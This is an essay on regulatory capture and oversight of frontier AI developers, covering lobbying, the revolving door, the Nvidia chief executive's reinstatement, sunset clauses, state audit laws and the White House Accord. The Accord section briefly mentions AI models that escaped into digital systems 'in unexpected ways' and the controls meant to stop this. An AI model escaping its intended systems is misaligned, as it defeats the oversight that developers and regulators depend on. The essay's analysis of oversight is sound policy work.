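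Stigler was mainly interested in industries that use rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Critics of AI policy allege both kinds, often by the same companies.

In 2024 Kevin Wei, a researcher affiliated with RAND, and three colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry might capture American policy. The experts worried most about absent, weak or lopsided regulation, so they mainly had corrosive capture in mind. Fifteen said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 the funding and shaping of academic research, and nine the control of information. The sample is small, so the study is most useful as a list of things to look for. The researchers recorded what experts believed and did not test whether industry influence had changed any policy.

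### Five channels of influence

The table matches each channel with the arrangement most exposed to it.

| Channel | Most exposed arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the firm for information | Government testing before release | The developer chooses which version to share and when |
| Movement of staff | Licensed operator | An official's decisions are worth a lot to companies that might hire her |
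| Political money | Government-chartered corporation | Its privileges are valuable and depend on Congress |
| Financial interest in the firm | Government equity stake | A strict rule lowers the value of the state's own shares |
| Belief that the firm is indispensable | National-security contract | The military comes to rely on one supplier |

A developer can mislead officials without lying, by explaining in detail what a rule would cost and saying little about what it would prevent. An agency with few experts may not notice what is missing. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

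Officials can discount what an interested party tells them. In December 2025 the Republican senator John Kennedy skipped a meeting with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, because he didn't consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on selling chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Kennedy could ask plenty of other people about chips, but an official who wants to know about an unreleased model may have only the developer to ask.

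**Staff.** Suppose an official earns $200,000 a year and could earn $1 million a year at a developer for five years. If a strict decision cut her chance of an offer by five percentage points, it would cost her an expected $200,000. But she might also gain from being strict, because companies will pay more for someone who wrote demanding rules and knows how to satisfy them.

Research on other agencies supports both possibilities. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents were of lower quality, judging by citations. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that more bank supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, which is hard to explain if banks were rewarding leniency.

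AI companies have hired widely from both parties. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, went to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to lead a team on frontier policy and internal governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Financial News (2026) also lists Chris Lehane, a former adviser to President Clinton who is now an OpenAI executive, and Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, who advises Anthropic. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes such hiring, first counted 98 former senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry, and later more than 100. The group includes companies such as Amazon and Meta in its count, and doesn't try to show that anyone changed a decision to get a job.

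Recruiting well-connected people may also achieve little. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Two weeks later Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

Fear of capture can also disrupt an agency's leadership. The Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic, and chose Chris Fall to run its testing centre instead (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned after a few months, and the Associated Press reports that the centre still has no permanent director.

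Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has since advised the US government on technology, and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A safety committee needs people with his knowledge, and his statement suggests that he has not agreed to keep quiet in return for the seat. His appointment could still make regulators trust OpenAI more than its conduct deserves. He seems aware of this, since he asked outsiders to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

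**Political money.** Suppose a weaker rule is worth $2 billion to one developer and costs each of 340 million Americans $10, or $3.4 billion in all. The developer can profitably spend $50 million to get the rule, but hardly anyone will spend a day fighting it to save $10. This imbalance is the core of Stigler's theory of regulation.

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $180,000 a quarter in early 2024 to $1.1 million a quarter by the end of 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*. The later rate is about $4.4 million a year, one-fourth of what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together spent on lobbying in an average year before they failed.

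The sums spent on elections are much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports more regulation. The industry is therefore funding opposing policies, and the two sides partly cancel each other out. Anthropic's spending would count as capture only if the rules it wants serve the company at the public's expense. Sacks alleges that they do, and Anthropic's supporters deny it.

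**Financial interest.** A state that owns shares in a developer has a reason to treat it leniently, and so does an official who owns shares personally. The official's conflict of interest may be stronger, because the official alone keeps any gain on those personal shares.

Officials can't credibly threaten a supplier they believe is indispensable. They may also come to treat its problems as the country's own, even when the company hasn't asked them to. Their belief may be correct, as it partly was for Claude during the Iran war, but it is hard to check when the people best placed to judge work for the supplier.

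### When the state directs the firm

A government can also use its power over a firm's contracts, licences and exports to make the firm serve political ends. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture doesn't cover this, because the firm did not seek it, but the public may be no better off than if the firm had captured the government.

In August 2025 Trump called for the dismissal of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his past investments in Chinese technology companies. Several executives, including Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, spoke up for Tan, according to Semafor's *At Intel and beyond, CEOs find success going direct*. Tan met Trump on 11 August, the president praised him, and the government soon announced its stake in Intel. Intel's board had reason to wonder whether Tan's job depended on the deal, though nobody has shown that it did.

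Testers can come under political direction too. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the Commerce Department's testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could mute findings that embarrass the industry, though a tester under political control could as easily be harsh on a company the president dislikes. Others think the connection could bring the centre more money and attention.

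### The reinstatement of Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was also close to Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer and was accused of passing restricted chips to China, which it denies.

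Huang admitted an affair on 8 November and resigned days later. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. On 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him.

Trump and Vice President Vance had spent the weekend talking to Nvidia's directors. According to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, which is based on unnamed officials and others familiar with the talks, the board asked for assurances that Huang was not under investigation and wanted to know what Trump would say in public. The attorney general confirmed that the government had no legal issue with Huang, and the two sides agreed on the wording of Trump's congratulatory post in advance.

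| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Trump pressed the board to rehire Huang | Established. Trump said that he "convinced them", and Nvidia acknowledged "input" from senior officials |
| Trump dialled into a board meeting | Unconfirmed. Unnamed sources told Semafor so, but Trump said only that he had a representative there |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Alleged. The FBI is investigating, and China denies it |
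| Smugglers took Nvidia chips to China | Huang said under questioning that he believed so, but denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it suspected |
| Trump or Lutnick acted for financial gain | Alleged. Lawmakers are asking about it, and no inquiry has established it |

The accounts also conflict on who took part. The Associated Press report *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (WFTV) says Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent helped persuade the board. CBS News reports that Lutnick stayed out of the weekend's planning and that Bessent had private doubts about Huang's return.

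Trump's motives can only be inferred. According to The Standard's *Trump intervened in Nvidia reinstatement*, he and Vance were convinced that only Huang could protect American open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. This is an example of the indispensability channel. Trump also held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025. If his holdings hadn't changed, the 31% jump in the share price on 23 November would have added roughly $4 million to $18 million, though much of that only made up for recent losses. The White House says outside institutions manage the portfolio and he has no say in it. Huang testified on 3 December that he hadn't known about the stake and didn't believe Trump expected anything in return, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

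The reinstatement looks more like political direction than capture, since the president changed a company decision rather than the company changing a public one. Boyle, Green and Trentmann report in *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump* that John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, complained of a board run "out of the hip pocket of the White House". But Huang had pleaded publicly for his job and, according to CBS News, told the White House that the directors would need reassurance. The directors may also have wanted him back for their own reasons, as the share price was collapsing.

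Export controls are a better place to look for capture. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China a chip designed for that market. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against the ban to Trump in the Oval Office, and within days the company announced that the administration was reversing it, according to The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. In December, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

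Policy moved in Nvidia's favor twice, and Huang openly pushed for both changes. People disagree about whether the changes also went against the public interest. Huang argues that American chips should be the world's standard and that restrictions haven't slowed China, while most members of Congress see chip sales to China as a security risk. Trump may simply have found Huang's argument convincing, and his government stood to collect a share of the revenue.

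Commerce's handling of Megaspeed raises a more specific suspicion. According to Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarize, its agents spent months investigating the company for smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The transfer could have been an escalation, since the Justice Department brings criminal cases. But Bessent complained that other agencies had supported blacklisting Megaspeed "for months", and Commerce blacklisted it only on 23 November, the day Nvidia announced Huang's return. Records showing what Nvidia's lawyers asked for and why Commerce waited would settle much of this.

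The board's decision may not last. Trump backed Huang again on 4 December but told Republicans in Congress to do what they wanted. The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* quotes a business professor who thinks the directors will most likely dismiss Huang. Nvidia has meanwhile changed its plan for a compliance chief, who will now report partly to Huang.

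### Learning or capture?

Defenders of close contact argue that regulators learn from it. Nobody outside the developers has much experience of training frontier models, and an agency that kept its distance would write rules for outdated systems. Contact doesn't have to produce favours either. Anthropic's Tom Brown discussed safety risks with Emil Michael and Lutnick on 15 September, and the Pentagon then said that its stance on the company "has not changed", according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

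Carpenter (2004) models a regulator that approves products, learns from experience and wants to protect its reputation. Such a regulator can favour established firms without being captured, because it knows more about them. If officials cleared OpenAI's next model faster than a start-up's, that alone would not prove capture.

Comparing officials who judge the same companies gives better evidence of capture. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American state banks on a fixed schedule, so differences between their ratings can't come from differences between the banks. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state ones. The gap mostly reflected state supervisors' concern for local economies and, to some extent, their smaller resources, though it looked like capture. The study found no support for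 the idea that state supervisors were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at banks. Governments could alternate teams of AI testers in the same way, but with only a few major models a year, they would need a long time to detect any but large differences between the teams.

Other signs can distinguish learning from capture sooner. An agency that has learned something can name the fact that changed its mind, and experts with no stake in the company can check it. It should also sometimes make rules stricter, whereas a captured agency will rarely move against the firm. The British institute's work with OpenAI passes this test, because the testers' reports led the company to make fixes. The White House testing framework looks worse, since large developers read it while most smaller ones could not. Representative Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and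 questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

Outsiders can no longer make most of these comparisons for the American testing centre because it has stopped publishing its evaluations. Congress began asking why in August.

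## Sunsets, audits and disclosure

Capture is hard to prove and even harder to undo, so legislators often write safeguards into an arrangement at the start. A sunset clause, which Fannie Mae's charter lacked, ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. An audit lets an outsider check a company's claims about itself. Disclosure lets legislators, courts and the public see the terms of a deal, which otherwise may come out only by accident, as they did when Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court.

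### The record of sunset clauses

Before a power expires, officials usually report on how they have used it, a committee holds hearings, and the legislature votes to renew, amend or drop it. If the legislature does nothing, the power ends, so the people who want to keep the arrangement have to get a law passed.

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. The laws scheduled state agencies and licensing boards for review. Most of these bodies survived, and those that legislators closed were mainly minor ones. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws, largely because the reviews took so much time and led to so few closures.

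Texas kept its sunset system, in which a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews most state agencies about every 12 years. By its own count, the state has abolished or merged more than 80 agencies since 1977. Legislators also use the reviews to rewrite the rules of agencies that survive, which is probably the larger benefit. But an expiry date gives leverage to anyone who can block the renewal bill. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board nearly shut down because of a fight over unrelated bills, including one on which bathrooms transgender people could use, and the governor had to call a special session to save it.

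Renewing powers that are due to expire can become routine, as it did with US surveillance law. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 of its powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, and it then extended the other two several times, once for only three months. The National Security Agency was using one of those two to collect the telephone records of most Americans. The Justice Department had written a description of the programme for legislators, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to other members before the 2011 vote, so many of them voted for renewal without knowing how the agency was using the power.

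Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then passed a law that ended the bulk collection. The sunset gave Congress an occasion to act once Snowden had made the programme public. In 2020 the two chambers could not agree on another renewal, and the remaining powers expired.

A power can also continue after the law granting it expires. In April 2024, shortly before another surveillance law was due to lapse, a court approved a further year of surveillance under it, which could have continued even if Congress had not renewed the law. Similarly, a ministry that holds a copy of an AI model can keep running it after its contract ends unless the contract requires it to delete the copy.

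A two- or three-year sunset would be sensible for frontier AI, since the models will be very different by then. Renewal should depend on a report made public months before the vote. Both sides should be able to manage if the arrangement expires. If expiry would shut down a system that soldiers rely on, legislators will renew the arrangement regardless of the report's findings.

### Illinois requires an audit

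California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not require outside audits of compliance (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Illinois added an audit requirement in a law signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

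The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires annual audits starting on 1 January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor's staff to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits protect secrets but make the auditor's work hard to recheck later.

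The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means whether it has followed the safety framework it wrote for itself. A developer that set modest standards and met them would pass. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls and explains any material deviations.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit provisions entitle state officials only to a redacted copy as well, although Cooley describes them as receiving the report itself.

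A bad report has no automatic consequence. The attorney general can sue a developer that ignores its own framework, skips the audit or makes misleading statements, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The penalty for breaking a framework gives developers a small reason to promise less in it, although they have to publish and justify any material change.

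The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 with the backing of AI companies, according to Governing (2026). Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information. The companies' support may mean that the duty is light, or that they saw a benefit in showing customers an independent report.

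### California certifies the auditors

California's SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but it does not require developers to hire one (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework.

An applicant proposes its own tests and methods. By January 2028 a state agency must set the criteria for choosing among applicants and the procedure for removing any that prove incompetent or compromised. Developers may pay these organizations at market rates, but again payment may not depend on the result. A developer benefits mainly if someone sues it, because having had an audit to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

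An earlier version would have created a state commission to write both minimum standards and more demanding safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law instead has the agency identify standards, with advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

A separate California bill, AB 1405, would set up a public registry of auditors and forbid them to negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters. A 2025 version also barred them from joining that company for 12 months after the audit, according to a California Legislature analysis. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the registry as preparation in case a later law required audits.

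Illinois now has an audit requirement but little detail on who is qualified to do the audits. A developer there could choose an auditor designated by California, which has a way to judge qualifications but doesn't require audits. However, California's criteria are due the day the Illinois requirement begins, which may be too late for the first round of audits.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

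A yearly audit may miss a lot in a company that trains models continuously. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, warned that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

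Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer and can watch training as it happens. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match him, according to the news agency ANI. They resemble the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who might notice a problem months before any formal test. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs those inspectors and plant operators cannot send them away, whereas a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can later withdraw their access.

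The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is also voluntary. Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

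1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Under the deadlines agreed on 3 December, the external auditors are due a month before the minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA (2026), so at first they may have little to audit against. The companies also agreed to announce, by the end of December, a process for controls that stop models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways", as happened in the summer's escapes.

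The companies' weakest promise is about the board committee. It would have to act on a bad audit, but the companies only "aim to" convene it. Nvidia's committee would come from the board that reinstated Jensen Huang after the president's lobbying, so it might struggle to overrule management.

| | Compulsory? | Who hires the auditor | What the auditor checks | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
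| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Developer | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Redacted report; attorney general may sue |
| California SB 813 | No | Any developer that wants an audit | Risks of a model or system, by the auditor's approved methods | Nothing automatic |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | No | Left to the parties | Compliance with state law | Penalties only for auditors who break the rules |
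| Embedded evaluators | No | Developer | Whatever the developer allows | Developer decides |
| White House Accord | No | Company | Whether internal controls work | Board committee is to see that problems are fixed |

### Can the audited company buy a clean report?

In every scheme in the table, the developer can choose its own auditor. Critics say such audits give false assurance, because an auditor who wants to keep a client will go easy on it. Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor about $3 million in expected profit, even though the auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result.

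The best evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. These auditors reported many factories as just under the legal limit when they were well over it. In an experiment with several hundred factories, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to about half of them, paid those auditors from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. The auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they visited went on to pollute less.

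Defenders of AI audits compare them to financial audits, which companies also pay for. At a hearing on AB 1405, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition argued that businesses could not function without audited accounts, according to Citizen Portal. But Arthur Andersen collected $52 million from Enron in 2000, over half of it for services other than auditing, and approved its misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors and barring them from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. The board's inspections make financial audits more reliable than AI audits will be at first.

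Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce made a different objection at the same hearing. She argued that there are no objective standards yet for judging AI auditors, so a registry would produce uneven work that people would learn to distrust. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly noted that the audits in OpenAI's blueprint depend on groundwork that the blueprint never mentions. When Illinois legislators debated whether enough qualified auditors existed, Representative Daniel Didech pointed to small specialist firms and the large accounting firms. The accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is most of what Illinois asks, but that does not qualify them to judge whether a model is dangerous.

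Illinois could adopt Gujarat's approach to audits without much new administration. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Developers would probably object that they could no longer choose which auditors see their secrets.

Honest audits can also make a company more secretive. Cooley warns that regulators may use an audit report to guide their inquiries and that it may become evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege. A company that follows this advice may route its most worrying findings through its lawyers.

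### What outsiders may see

American agencies publish the value and recipient of most contracts but seldom the full text. Anyone can request more under the Freedom of Information Act, but its exemptions for classified information and for confidential business information, including trade secrets, cover much of an AI deal. The Supreme Court widened the business exemption in 2019, when it ruled that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.

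Illinois added its own exemptions, so the public can't request reports of critical safety incidents, developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally, or unredacted audits. From 2029 the state will publish a yearly summary without company names. The secrecy makes sense while a flaw can still be exploited, but the exemptions have no end date.

The executive branch can put the details of classified deals in a classified annex, which members of Congress may read in a secure room, but few do. The Washington Post found that no more than six senators read past the five-page summary of the main intelligence report before the 2002 vote on war with Iraq. Members who read such documents can't discuss them publicly, so in 2011 Senator Ron Wyden could only warn that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government interpreted the Patriot Act.

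A committee chair can sometimes make government records public. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released export licensing records. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, although none had shipped by then. The records were six months old, but they let outsiders check officials' claims about export policy against licensing decisions.

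Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can demand a department's records and subpoena its contractors, but their independence is limited. The defence secretary can stop his department's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations, as long as Congress is told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

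The most successful American precedent for overseeing secret contracts is a Senate committee that Harry Truman set up in March 1941 to investigate defence spending. It held more than 400 public hearings over seven years. In 1943 it found that a steel company had been faking strength tests on ship plates, and that an engine maker had sold defective aircraft engines with the help of army inspectors. In both cases the military had relied on tests it did not control. The committee had its own investigators and the power to compel testimony. It also left military strategy alone, which made it harder for the armed forces to refuse to cooperate.

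Secrecy limited even Truman's committee. When its investigators asked about a vast plant at Hanford, Washington, in June 1943, the secretary of war asked Truman to leave it alone, and he agreed. The plant was being built to make plutonium for the atomic bomb, and Truman learned the full story only after he became president. An AI project that officials considered equally secret could be just as hard to investigate.

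### A classified contract, a stake and a veto

Suppose the Pentagon signs a classified contract, worth $200 million a year, with a listed developer. The government also takes 5% of the developer's shares, worth $20 billion, and the developer's charter lets the defence secretary veto the release of any model that fails a classified test. All these terms expire after three years unless Congress renews them.

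| | Sunset | Audit | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of the model | Ends the supply of new versions; the old copy may keep running | Inspector general, unless the defence secretary forbids it | Classified annex only |
| Government stake | Forces a sale or a vote to keep it | Government Accountability Office can check the price paid | Company filings, except for classified details |
| Release veto | Returns the decision to the developer | Inspector general can compare decisions with test results | Number of vetoes can be public; reasons may stay in the annex |

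The government's equity stake is the easiest part to oversee, since its price and size are not military secrets. State law would add little disclosure. Illinois requires privately held developers to name anyone who owns 5% or more, but publicly traded developers have to name only owners of 50% or more.

Blocking a model would probably lower the value of the government's own shares, so an official might approve one that failed the test. An inspector should also look for this in the veto decisions, and could catch it with the test scores. The company's own auditor under the Illinois law would have no reason to look, because the audit doesn't cover the government's conduct.

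A single expiry date would be a mistake because, as Texas discovered, one party can hold up renewal to get something else. The developer wants the contract, the Treasury might want the shares, and legislators might care most about the veto. Separate dates would let Congress end the stake and keep the veto. Congress would also need to decide whether the Pentagon must delete its copy of the model at expiry or may keep using it for a fixed period.

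None of these tools covers informal pressure. If the defence secretary phones a developer and the developer voluntarily postpones a launch, there is no veto to count or review, and a sunset can't end a power that nobody formally used. Legislators could require both sides to log their contacts about unreleased models, but enforcement would depend on someone being willing to report missing entries. Illinois protects employees who reveal a catastrophic danger or a breach of its law, but that protection would not cover reporting such a call.

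## Do hybrids do better than private or state control?

Audits, sunset clauses and disclosure rules are worth their cost only if the arrangements they protect are better than the alternatives. After Anthropic released Mythos, a commission of the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, called for "a new model of public and private partnership". Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* also wants companies to lead innovation while governments keep the decisions on defence. The argument for hybrids of this kind has four premises:

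1. Private developers left to themselves spend too little on safety and security.
2. Full state ownership would lose talent and speed, and would concentrate power.
3. A hybrid keeps the private drive to innovate and adds public control.
4. The failures of hybrids, such as capture, cost less than these gains.

### Testing the premises

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $100 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm. If the developer would bear only a twentieth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the precaution saves it only $50 million, so it has no financial reason to pay for it.

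Competition may partly correct this. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that rivals have reasons to scrutinize each other's models, publish safety research and build safer systems, so long as customers want safety and can recognize it. According to CNAS (2026), a security think tank, businesses and governments tend to be cautious buyers, but consumers often know little about the risks, and some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Models that developers use only internally have no outside customers. The first premise is therefore most convincing for internal models and for harm to people other than the buyer.

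Supporters of public AI dispute the second premise. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, blame decades of contracting out for the government's lack of expertise, and expect "a more affordable mission-driven staff" if it hired experts directly. Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, replies in *A critique of the call for public AI* that no such affordable staff exists. He thinks people will keep leaving until the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. He says he is an expert in neither AI nor policy, but the pay gap that the Federation of American Scientists describes supports his argument. Britain's institute has hired enough specialists to test frontier models, though training such models would take many more. Los Alamos recruited brilliant physicists, but it did so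 in wartime and had no private competitors.

The third premise can fail if a hybrid combines a company in a hurry with officials who don't understand its product. The Fable 5 restriction looks like such a failure if Anthropic's own tests are right. OpenAI's work with British testers went better, because it led to fixes without the state owning or seizing anything. The premise seems to hold where the state has its own experts and seems doubtful elsewhere.

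Nobody has measured the costs that the fourth premise compares, and some stay hidden for years, as Fannie Mae's did, but we can still estimate how much a hybrid would have to reduce risk under assumed figures. Suppose that delay, administration and capture together cost $5 billion a year, and that the worst accident would do $1 trillion of damage. The hybrid would then break even if it reduced the yearly chance of that accident by half a percentage point. Someone who puts the chance at 2% may find this plausible, but someone who puts it at 0.1% would have to reject the hybrid, since even eliminating the risk would save only $1 billion a year on average.

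### What a contract can't specify

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private firm. Its main example is prisons, but the model is general. A facility's manager can put effort into two kinds of new idea. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves c(e) and lowers quality by b(e). Effort *i* on improving quality adds β(i), net of its extra cost.

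The contract covers only a basic service. It is too vague to forbid either kind of idea, and no court could verify the results well enough to enforce a clause about them. Once the manager has an idea, he and the government bargain over it and split the gain equally. The facility's owner has to approve any change to it.

A private owner can cut costs without the government's approval, so he keeps the whole saving. He has to bargain with the government to be paid for better quality, so he gets half of that gain. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change. The government could replace him and still use part of his idea, so he can bargain only over the share of the gain that would be lost without him. This share is λ, which lies between 0 and 1.

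Each manager adds effort until one more dollar's worth brings him a dollar. Writing c′ for the saving from a little more effort, and b′ and β′ in the same way, these assumptions give:

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | ½β′ = 1 |
| Public manager | ½λ(c′ − b′) = 1 | ½λβ′ = 1 |

The private owner ignores b′, the damage that cost cutting does to quality, so he cuts costs too far. He also does too little to improve quality, though at least as much as the public manager, who also cuts costs too little. Private provision is therefore usually cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower. The more cost cutting damages quality, the stronger the case for the state to run the service.

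### Applying the model to a release

A frontier developer could cut costs by shortening the tests before a release, or improve quality by building a better safeguard. A law can require "adequate" testing, but officials and courts will struggle to say whether a particular month of tests was adequate. Hart and colleagues note that any regulation amounts to an incomplete contract, so the same reasoning applies to a regulated developer. They also observe that the right to use an asset may matter more than legal ownership of it. A state could therefore hold authority over releases without owning any of the company.

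The paper does not cover regulation, but its method extends to a hybrid in which the developer owns the model but needs the state's consent to shorten its tests. Suppose the saving is 4√e, the gain from better quality is 4√i and λ is one half. The table shows the total net benefit in billions of dollars, using invented figures.

| Public's loss for each dollar saved | Private owner | State owner | Private owner, state consent to cuts |
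|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| $0.50 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| $0.90 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| $1.50 | −5.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Private ownership does best when shorter tests do the public little harm. The hybrid does better once the public loses more than about 33 cents for each dollar the shorter tests save. The hybrid also beats state ownership in every row, because its manager is harder to replace and so has more reason to look for improvements.

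The last row breaks the paper's assumption that the harm from a cut never exceeds the savings. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. Frontier AI may well be such a case, since launching a month early might earn a developer $1 billion and add more than that in expected harm.

The hybrid's advantage depends on officials who can estimate the harm and want to prevent it. If they can't, they will refuse good releases and approve bad ones. In the first three rows the developer also pays for the state's consent, for example through a lower price, while in the last row the state refuses. Such payments resemble Nvidia's deal to share its China revenue in return for export licences, which gave the government a reason to grant them.

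In the model, the government is also the only customer, while frontier developers sell to millions of people. Those customers reward better AI systems, which makes private ownership more attractive than it appears in the table. They pay much less for protecting strangers, so a public veto would need to cover that part of quality.

### One project or several

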